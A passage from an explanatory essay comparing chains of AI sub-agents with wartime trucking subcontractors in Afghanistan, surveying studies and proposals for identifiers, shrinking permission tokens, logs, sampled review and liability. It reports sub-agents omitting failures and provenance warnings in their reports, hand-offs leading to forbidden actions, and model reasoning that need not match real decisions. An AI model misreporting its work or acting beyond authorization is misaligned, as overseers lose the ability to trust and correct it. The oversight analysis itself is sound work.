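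In the last row, the rule had lost its force in at least 65 percent of trials without leading to a forbidden action. Anyone who checked only the final action would have concluded that those hand-offs worked. One set of notes led to the forbidden action 85.2 percent of the time. When the researchers told the last model to check for authorization first, that rate fell to 1.6 percent, although the notes were as bad as before. Putting the complete rule back into the notes reduced it to zero, which is good evidence that the missing information had caused the forbidden actions.

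Sun and colleagues used invented tasks and chose kinds of notes that put pressure on the rule, such as a looming deadline or a claim that everyone already agreed. They also simulated a series of hand-offs within a single response. Their percentages therefore should not be read as failure rates for ordinary office software. The 9.9 percent from *AppSci-Bench* is a better guide to how often a lead agent omits something when the task isn't designed to make it fail, but it comes from only one system.

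### Measured losses on the way up

*Lost in Delegation* (2026) looked at AI search, where a lead agent sends queries to a sub-agent. In one case, the lead agent wanted an economic growth figure from the World Bank's website. The sub-agent could not open the page because the site did not allow automated visitors. It did not mention this in its report, so the lead agent kept sending it back to the same page. The researchers tried instructing sub-agents to report such failures and banning repeats of the same query in other words, but the gains were limited.

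That failure mostly wasted time. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes a more dangerous one, in which someone plants a forged file among the documents the agents consult. A strong model that reads the file itself notices that nothing shows where it came from, and almost never accepts its claim. When a weaker model read the file and reported to the strong one, its report mentioned the unknown origin in only 96 of 180 cases. The strong model accepted the forged claim 75 times.

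When the sub-agent was as strong as the lead agent, the error rate was no higher than when the strong model worked alone. The extra errors in this test therefore came from giving the reading to a weaker model, not from delegation itself. Using a weaker model is tempting because reading is most of the work and weaker models are cheaper. The researchers acknowledge that they did not control what the sub-agents included, so they can't prove that the missing warnings caused the mistakes. That is the most likely explanation, since the lead agent usually rejected the file when it read it directly.

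Splitting information among equal agents can also lead to worse decisions. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running other models 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The best model lost much less accuracy than the others, so part of the problem may go away as models improve.

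### Whole systems

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of these failures. Six experts reviewed runs of seven multi-agent systems on more than 200 tasks. Depending on the system, 41 to 86.7 percent of runs failed. Models have since improved so much that these rates are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still use the paper's list of 14 kinds of failure, in a dataset that has grown to 1,642 runs. The list has three groups: poor system design, misunderstandings between agents, and weak checking of the result.

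*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which argues that autonomous AI will always need human judgment somewhere, matches these groups to three places to check: the instructions each agent receives, the hand-offs between agents, and the test for whether the joint work is finished. HNT had instructions in section 4.9 of the contract and used delivery as the test of whether the work was finished, but it had almost no check on the hand-offs.

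Checking only whether a run finished can also miss ordinary mistakes. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any error message. It also used several language models to judge why runs had failed, and they sometimes disagreed even when given the same information.

Adding agents does not necessarily add checking. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,211 debates in which agents discussed a question over several rounds and got it wrong. In 94.9 percent of them, the agents failed to recover from an error or make use of a correction. Of 500 sampled debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2 percent also contained at least one mistake, but the agents usually recovered. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Giving the agents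 a way to look things up cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 percent.

These agents were equals in a debate, mostly running on small models, so the numbers do not apply to a chain of sub-agents. Still, something similar happened with HNT, where extra prime contractors used the same trucks and guards. Another agent helps more if it brings information that the others lack.

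### A proof that a computer can check

Some very large delegation chains work well. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof on paper was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote the new version in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The code is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

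*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that dozens of agents did this work under one researcher's direction. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could look up which statements still needed a proof without relying on another agent's summary.

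Martin and colleagues then ran a larger experiment, published in November, without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the agents. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. The new version was a seventh as long as the first and took a third as many output tokens, the units of text that a model produces. The agents had a head start, because they received a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the September proof. They tracked their work in a shared database.

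No person could have read everything the helpers did, but nobody had to do so to know the proof was right. If a helper had skipped a step or wrongly reported that a piece was finished, Lean would have rejected that piece. A mathematician still has to confirm that the final statement in Lean is Fermat's Last Theorem, but that means reading a short statement and its definitions instead of millions of lines.

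HNT had no such check, because a delivery looked the same at the gate whether or not anyone had paid a warlord. A proof's validity depends only on the proof, but whether a delivery or a photograph is acceptable can also depend on how someone got it. In those cases, even a perfect inspection of the product is not enough. The editor can see that the bird in a photograph is a wallcreeper, but can't tell from the image whether the publisher has the right to print it.

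Lean also could not show how the agents had behaved. It would accept a valid proof from an agent that had deleted another agent's files or tried to reach the internet. Anthropic used separate safeguards against such behavior. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, without internet access. One program checked every command and file change before it took effect, and another reviewed the agents' actions afterward.

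### How far the comparison goes

Writers on AI agents usually compare them with companies, as Osmani does. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that even an organization of capable people can fail badly if its structure is flawed. Anthropic compares groups of agents with markets, courts and peer review, and says agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

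Nobody seems to have compared AI agents with wartime subcontractors in particular. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* comes closest, applying principal-agent theory to chains of AI agents. It proposes measuring how far the agents' work departs from what the user authorized, as well as whether they completed the task. By the first measure, the 40 photographs count as a failure, as do many of the convoys that reached Kandahar intact.

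The two kinds of chain are most alike in the middle, where every company between the Army and Ruhullah, and every agent between the editor and the copied photographs, passed on a shorter version of what it had received. Several accounts can also come from one source, as with the Army's reports on its convoys. In the editor's chain, three agents vouch for two photographs that only the last agent found.

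The motives are less alike. Ruhullah made millions of dollars from an arrangement that the Army could not see, and the brokers above him had reason to keep it hidden. A sub-agent started by the user's own software gains nothing by leaving something out, and most of the losses in these experiments seem to come from carelessness or too much eagerness to finish. Another company, however, may profit when its agent takes a shortcut.

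Sub-agents also hold no territory, which makes them far easier to replace than Ruhullah was. If a sub-agent seems untrustworthy, the lead agent can start another in seconds, or give the same job to two and compare the results. One exception may be an agent that is the only way into a booking system or database. The company that runs it can set its terms, much as Ruhullah did on Highway 1.

However, a replacement may repeat the mistake. Unlike Afghan commanders, who differed from one another, agents that run on the same model tend to do the same thing in similar circumstances. When Anthropic set 30 agents to work on a game, 18 independently gave their branch of the code the same name. If one sub-agent decides that a picture without a visible copyright notice is free to use, hundreds of others will probably decide the same.

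The mistakes can also pile up before anyone notices. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. By comparison, HNT ran at most about 8,000 truck missions a month, and its contractors had most of a year to complain to the Army before the payments became a public scandal.

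The biggest difference in the user's favor is that software can record everything a sub-agent reads, writes and does. Nobody could have kept such a record of Ruhullah's phone calls. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that its toolkit for building agents saves each session and can send records of the agents' activity to a company's existing monitoring software. Not every product offers this much. According to *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, the sub-agents' reports could be read in Claude Code, but Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, exposed no channel for them. With Agent2Agent, the record normally doesn't include what happens inside the other company's systems.

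Even a complete record is useful only if someone examines it. If all 1,000 agents in the November experiment worked for the full 28.7 hours, one person working full time would need about 14 years to watch each of them in real time. Anthropic used its monitoring software instead, so the people in charge were again relying on a summary, although unlike the Army's, it did not come from the parties doing the work.

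## Making a chain of AI agents visible: records, permissions and liability

The US military had to ask its contractors who was guarding the trucks, and the contractors often did not know. Developers of AI agents are better placed, because they can write software that requires every sub-agent to have a name, a spending limit and a log before it starts. Most proposals for making delegation chains visible resemble something the military tried, or could have tried, in Afghanistan, so the trucking case gives some idea of how these proposals might fail.

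### Identifiers

The simplest identifier is a label on a request showing that an AI agent sent it. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, also proposed a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent. This identifier could link to a description of the copy's goal, tools and user, and whether a person or another agent started it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) adds a list of any agents the copy has started.

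With such lists, people could follow a chain in both directions. The editor who ordered 40 bird photographs could start from the lead agent and find the photo-finding agent three hand-offs away. The photographer whose pictures it copied could trace the chain back to the editor. Ordinary logins don't allow this. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that a login token works with one service and does not link sub-agents to the agent that created them.

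In Afghanistan, the counterpart was naming and vetting subcontractors. A registration number for each security provider would have avoided the confusion over how to spell Ruhullah's name. Watan's number would also have appeared in the records of seven of the eight prime contractors, so the Army could have seen how much it depended on one company.

But a number helps only if somebody registers the person. If Watan had registered itself but not Commander Ruhullah, the trail would have ended at Watan. Similarly, Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an AI agent had created a sub-agent. A company that runs the whole chain can mostly avoid this problem because its own software starts the sub-agents and can number them, but it can't number agents that another company starts through an Agent2Agent connection. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic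 AI* (2025) proposes giving every sub-agent a checkable link to its parent, but the other company would have to take part.

A name also doesn't show whether an agent is any good. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggest that auditors could certify facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive information. They also caution that TrustARC, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with TrustARC's seal were less trustworthy than those without. An untrustworthy site presumably had more to gain from a seal, just as Ruhullah had more to gain from Watan's license than a reputable company would have.

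Identifiers can harm users' privacy. Someone who knows which services an agent uses can plant malicious instructions there, and people with good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers, could lose it. Chan and colleagues respond that an identifier can link to a legal identity without making it public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when someone needs it for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. This seems a reasonable compromise. It would also have suited HNT, because the Army needed the guards' names but the prime contractors' competitors did not.

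*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace a misbehaving agent without registering every agent in advance. An investigator puts a distinctive phrase or idea, called a canary, into text that the agent will read. The company that supplies the agent then searches its records for the canary to find the customer. In tests on real agents, simple phrases worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing. But the method finds the owner of only one agent in the chain. For the copied photographs, the trail would presumably lead to the company that offered the photo-finding agent, and that company would still have to reveal who had hired it.

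Few agents identified themselves reliably at the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable technical details that a website could use to recognize them, while six sent details that resembled an ordinary Chrome browser. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests so that a website could verify where they came from. Some of these companies have probably improved since then. These figures cover only how agents identify themselves to outsiders, and naming their sub-agents would be a further step.

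### Permissions that can only shrink

A shop that knows which agent it is dealing with still needs to know what the agent may do. Many websites already use a standard called OAuth for this. For example, it lets a calendar service read a user's flight bookings without needing their airline password. The user approves the request, and the calendar service gets a token, a piece of data that grants limited access.

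In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) use three tokens to extend this to AI agents. One identifies the user and another identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and authorizes the agent to act for the user. It can also set limits and an expiry date. A service that receives all three can check who sent the agent and what it may do.

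They also suggest a way to pass limits to a second agent. A project-management agent might ask another company's accounting agent for financial data and describe the limits in ordinary language. Before starting, the accounting agent would reply with its own precise version of the limits, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset. The user or the first agent would then approve that version and keep it on file. With this check on the hand-off, the second-tier sub-agent in the editor's chain might have replied that "suitable for a book" meant a high-resolution image, and the agent above could have noticed that the print rights were missing.

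South and colleagues do not trust language models to enforce limits written in ordinary language, because a model can misread them or fall for a trick. They would rely mainly on limits that conventional software can enforce, such as which files an agent can open or which accounts it can pay. A user's condition therefore has to become something that software can check. The editor could replace "with print rights" with a list of five picture agencies that sell print licenses, and allow payments only to them. The record of the three hand-offs would then look like this:

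| After hand-off | Acting for | Current actor | Earlier actors | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The editor | First-tier sub-agent | Lead agent | Spend up to $2,000 at the five agencies |
| 2 | The editor | Second-tier sub-agent | First-tier sub-agent, lead agent | Spend up to $500 at the five agencies |
| 3 | The editor | Photo-finding agent | Second-tier sub-agent, first-tier sub-agent, lead agent | Spend up to $40 at the five agencies |

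The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), a standard from the body that develops many of the internet's technical rules, already provides a format for the middle columns. It lets an agent exchange its token for a new one when it passes a job on. The new token has an "actor" field that names whoever is acting now, with the earlier actors nested inside it.

The last column needs a way to stop a sub-agent from raising its own limit. Three Google DeepMind researchers, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose tokens that anyone can restrict further but nobody can loosen. They would base them on existing designs, one of which, called macaroons, works roughly as follows. The payment service keeps a secret key and uses a one-way function F, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each new limit produces a new code:

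code₁ = F(secret key, "up to $2,000 at the five agencies")

code₂ = F(code₁, "up to $500")

code₃ = F(code₂, "up to $40")

Each agent passes on the list of limits and the newest code, but not the older codes. When the photo-finding agent tries to spend money, the payment service recomputes the codes from its key and the list, and rejects the payment if the last one does not match the agent's code. The agent would need code₂ to delete the $40 limit, and it never received that code.

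This would have caught the problem with the photographs, but only indirectly. The photo-finding agent could still have copied the two pictures, because it didn't need access to anything of the publisher's to do that. But the payment service would have refused to pay the $40 bill from the agent's company, which was not one of the five agencies, and the editor would have found out that something was wrong.

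Tokens of this kind do not limit total spending. If the first-tier sub-agent gives five sub-agents $500 each, every token is within the $2,000 limit, but together they allow $2,500. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this by reserving money against an overall limit before each purchase. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that services still have to enforce the limits, which a language model may have chosen.

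The Army's version was the flow-down clause, which was often missing from the contracts. A token carries its limits automatically, but it can only restrict things that pass through a system the principal controls. The convoys operated on cash, and once a trucking company had earned its fee for a trip, the money was its own, so no token could have stopped it from paying Ruhullah. A clause can at least prohibit such a payment, even if nobody enforces it.

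A signed record of each hand-off would have been more useful. If the Army had refused to pay for a mission until every company in the chain had signed for its part, the trucking companies could not have hired Watan without telling the prime contractors. Watan could still have left Ruhullah out, but investigators could then have used its false signed statement against it. The record would still not have shown the policeman whose account Task Force 2010 traced, because the truck suppliers were paying him for safe passage, not hiring him to do part of the job.

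### Gaps in the record, and reasons to hide it

The 2020 standard treats the earlier actors as "informational only" and tells services to ignore them when deciding whether to grant access. A shop that distrusted the second-tier sub-agent could not refuse the order for that reason and still follow the standard. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard also has no common rules for checking that the chain is complete and genuine. This draft would add such rules, with a choice of disclosing the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. A related draft on the IETF website (IETF, 2026) covers chains that use Agent2Agent, and *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record agents that act for people across organizations. None of these drafts is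 a standard yet.

Partial disclosure matters because companies may want to hide their suppliers. A broker that names its supplier risks losing the customer, who can go to the supplier directly. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the broker could check the supplier's work and send the customer a signed report. The customer would then need to assess only whether the broker checks work well, perhaps with help from an outside certifier.

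HNT is a bad precedent for this because the prime contractors mostly passed on what the trucking brokers told them. Signatures would have shown who sent each report, but not whether it was true. Disclosing the full chain to a trusted intermediary would protect the broker's business about as well, and an investigator could still find out who did the work.

Companies have gone furthest in using signed permissions for payments, probably because mistakes there quickly cost somebody money. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a user's signed authorization to the contents of a specific transaction and returns a receipt. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for agents' purchases, and Visa has one for identifying agents to merchants. Tomašev and colleagues note that Google's protocol limits how much a user can lose but can't check the quality of the work.

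Elsewhere, narrow permissions are harder to pass on. In Staufer and colleagues' index, 20 of the 30 agents supported the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools. According to Tomašev and colleagues, the protocol in early 2026 gave an agent either full use of a tool or none, and had no built-in way to pass on a narrower permission. They also criticized the Agent2Agent protocol for lacking a standard place for a chain of signatures.

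All this checking takes time and money. South and colleagues admit that users may have to log in separately to authorize an agent with each service, and that an identity provider such as Google could see which services every agent used. Tomašev and colleagues would skip the full procedure for short, low-risk tasks, where checking could cost more than the task is worth. They also want a minimum level of safety for everyone, because they worry that safety could become a luxury. For a $40 order, a spending limit and a list of sellers would cost very little, while an auditor's certificate would probably not be worth the expense.

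### Logs and sampled review

Tokens record an agent's permissions, and activity logs record its actions. Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper proposes that both the company running an agent and the services it uses should keep logs. This would give investigators two independent accounts, which the Army lacked. In the editor's chain, the agencies' records would show 38 sales, though the editor had 40 photographs.

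Tomašev and colleagues distinguish between checking the outcome of a task and checking the process. The Army checked the outcome when it inspected trucks at the gate. Checking the process would have meant riding along with the convoys, which was dangerous.

But the Army did not need to ride with every convoy. If a share p of all missions breaks a rule and an inspector picks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

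1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nobody knows how many HNT missions had guards the Army would have rejected. If half did, five ride-alongs would have had a 97 percent chance of finding at least one case, even with at least 6,000 missions a month. The observers would have seen the guards and their weapons, though probably not who paid whom.

Sampling works much less well for rare problems. If an agent breaks a rule in one task out of 1,000, reading the logs of 100 random tasks gives only a 10 percent chance of finding a case. A 95 percent chance takes about 3,000 logs, which is too many to read by hand, so reviewers need software that picks out the riskier tasks. Chan and colleagues suggest flagging large transactions or agents that run many sub-agents at once. A reviewer could then read every log in which an agent paid a new seller, for example, and a small random sample of the rest.

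Logs have one clear advantage over ride-alongs. People behave differently when they know someone is watching, as the Afghan soldiers outside Kandahar Airfield did. A reviewer can choose which logs to read after the agents have finished, so an agent can't behave well only on the tasks that someone will check.

Logs can mislead, however. Tomašev and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match how it reached its answer. A log of Ruhullah's escort in 2008 would have shown his men making phone calls just before the ambush, but only a recording of the calls would have shown whether they were arranging the attack.

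If software asks a person to approve too many steps, the person may start approving everything without reading, which South and colleagues call prompt fatigue. Tomašev and colleagues would reserve approval requests for uncertain or important steps. The editor should probably have to approve a new seller, but not each of 40 downloads.

Privacy is the strongest argument against keeping logs. If an agent handles someone's e-mail, shopping and medical appointments, its log records much of that person's private life. Business customers also worry about their trade secrets, and some choose services that promise not to keep logs. Chan and colleagues report that in 2024 even Google's "no-logging" option kept logs for 72 hours. That might be long enough to stop an attack in progress, but not to help a photographer who finds a copied picture in a book a year later. Chan and colleagues suggest giving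 most people access only to totals or anonymized records, and releasing a user's identity when an investigator shows a compelling need.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique that lets a company prove it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data. A company could use one to prove that an agent's purchases totaled less than $2,000, but not that a photographer had given permission, because that depends on a fact outside the calculation.

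Companies differ in what they let users see. In Staufer and colleagues' index, ten of the 30 agents gave detailed records of their actions and six gave summaries. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit.

Even a perfect log helps only if someone reads it in time. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that monitoring may not work well for agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. Sampling the logs can help with scale but not with speed, since an agent can place thousands of orders before anyone reads the first log. Spending limits protect better against that, as does requiring a person to approve anything that can't be undone.

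### Official standards are still at an early stage

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on some of these measures. The draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 5, 2026) asked for comments on a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* explains that the project would build a demonstration with commercially available technology and produce a practical guide. NIST launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, according to the National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

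The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses. Its co-author Galluzzo (2026) was still presenting the feedback and NIST's next steps in November, in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The paper is a proposal, so no company has to follow it. It deals mainly with identity and authorization, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) judged the tools for detecting and remedying harm by agents less mature.

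### Who answers for a sub-agent

If the law makes someone pay for a sub-agent's mistakes, that person has a reason to keep records and set limits. The common law, the rules that courts have built up in countries such as the United States and Britain, has long dealt with human agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which two parties agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. An agent who appoints a sub-agent is responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does.

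Suppose a publisher hires a human picture researcher, who appoints an assistant with the publisher's permission, and the assistant orders $500 worth of the wrong pictures. The publisher can hold the researcher responsible, but the picture agency cannot. Under Section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to outsiders for what the sub-agent does. The agency would therefore bill the publisher, which would have to recover the money from the researcher.

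Kolt uses this body of law, together with the economics of principals and agents, to analyze AI agents. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It is not clear whether the agent may delegate part of the work, what it has to report, or who is liable if something goes wrong. He argues that existing methods of control may not be enough, and that society needs new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible and assign liability for them.

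The rule on subagents is hard to apply to AI, because an AI agent is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. If all the sub-agents run on the publisher's own software, there is nobody between the publisher and the software's supplier for the rule to apply to. The publisher would at least have trouble blaming the agent. South and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost because the chatbot was part of the airline's own systems.

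Some legal scholars are therefore cautious. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and argues against applying it directly to AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that proposals like Kolt's rely heavily on the common law, which many countries do not use. A delegation chain could easily cross into one of those countries.

Contracts can fill part of the gap when different companies run the agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that if company A hires B and B hires C, then A can hold B liable for C's mistakes, and B can try to recover the loss from C. For long chains, they also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human user for new authority.

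Section 4.9 of the HNT contract made the prime contractors liable for security, which gave them a reason to pay Ruhullah. Making someone liable for a bad outcome encourages them to do whatever prevents it, including things the principal would not want. To discourage the payments, the Army would also have had to make the contractors liable for how they protected the convoys, which would have required records of who the guards were.

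One contractor asked the Army to deal with the warlord at Sharana or give written permission to pay him. The Army apparently did neither, and HNT carried on. An approval requirement works only if silence counts as a refusal, so that the trucks stay put until someone with authority signs. Software can easily enforce this, because an agent can wait indefinitely. But a user in a hurry may then approve the request without reading it, and the approval would mainly give the company someone to blame.

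A principal may also prefer not to know what its sub-agents are doing. If the law punishes only those who knew about a violation, a company has a reason to keep fewer logs, just as the Anti-Terrorism Act may discourage contractors from asking questions. A better rule would make a company liable for its sub-agents' violations whether or not it knew about them. The company would then have a reason to keep good records, which would help it recover its losses from the company further down the chain. The rule would be hard on a small publisher that had taken every reasonable precaution, so it would probably have to be combined with insurance or a cap on damages.

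Even this rule would not have made the Army ask about Ruhullah, because a prime contractor could not have sued the Army for failing to ask, and none of the officers who ignored the warnings stood to lose money.
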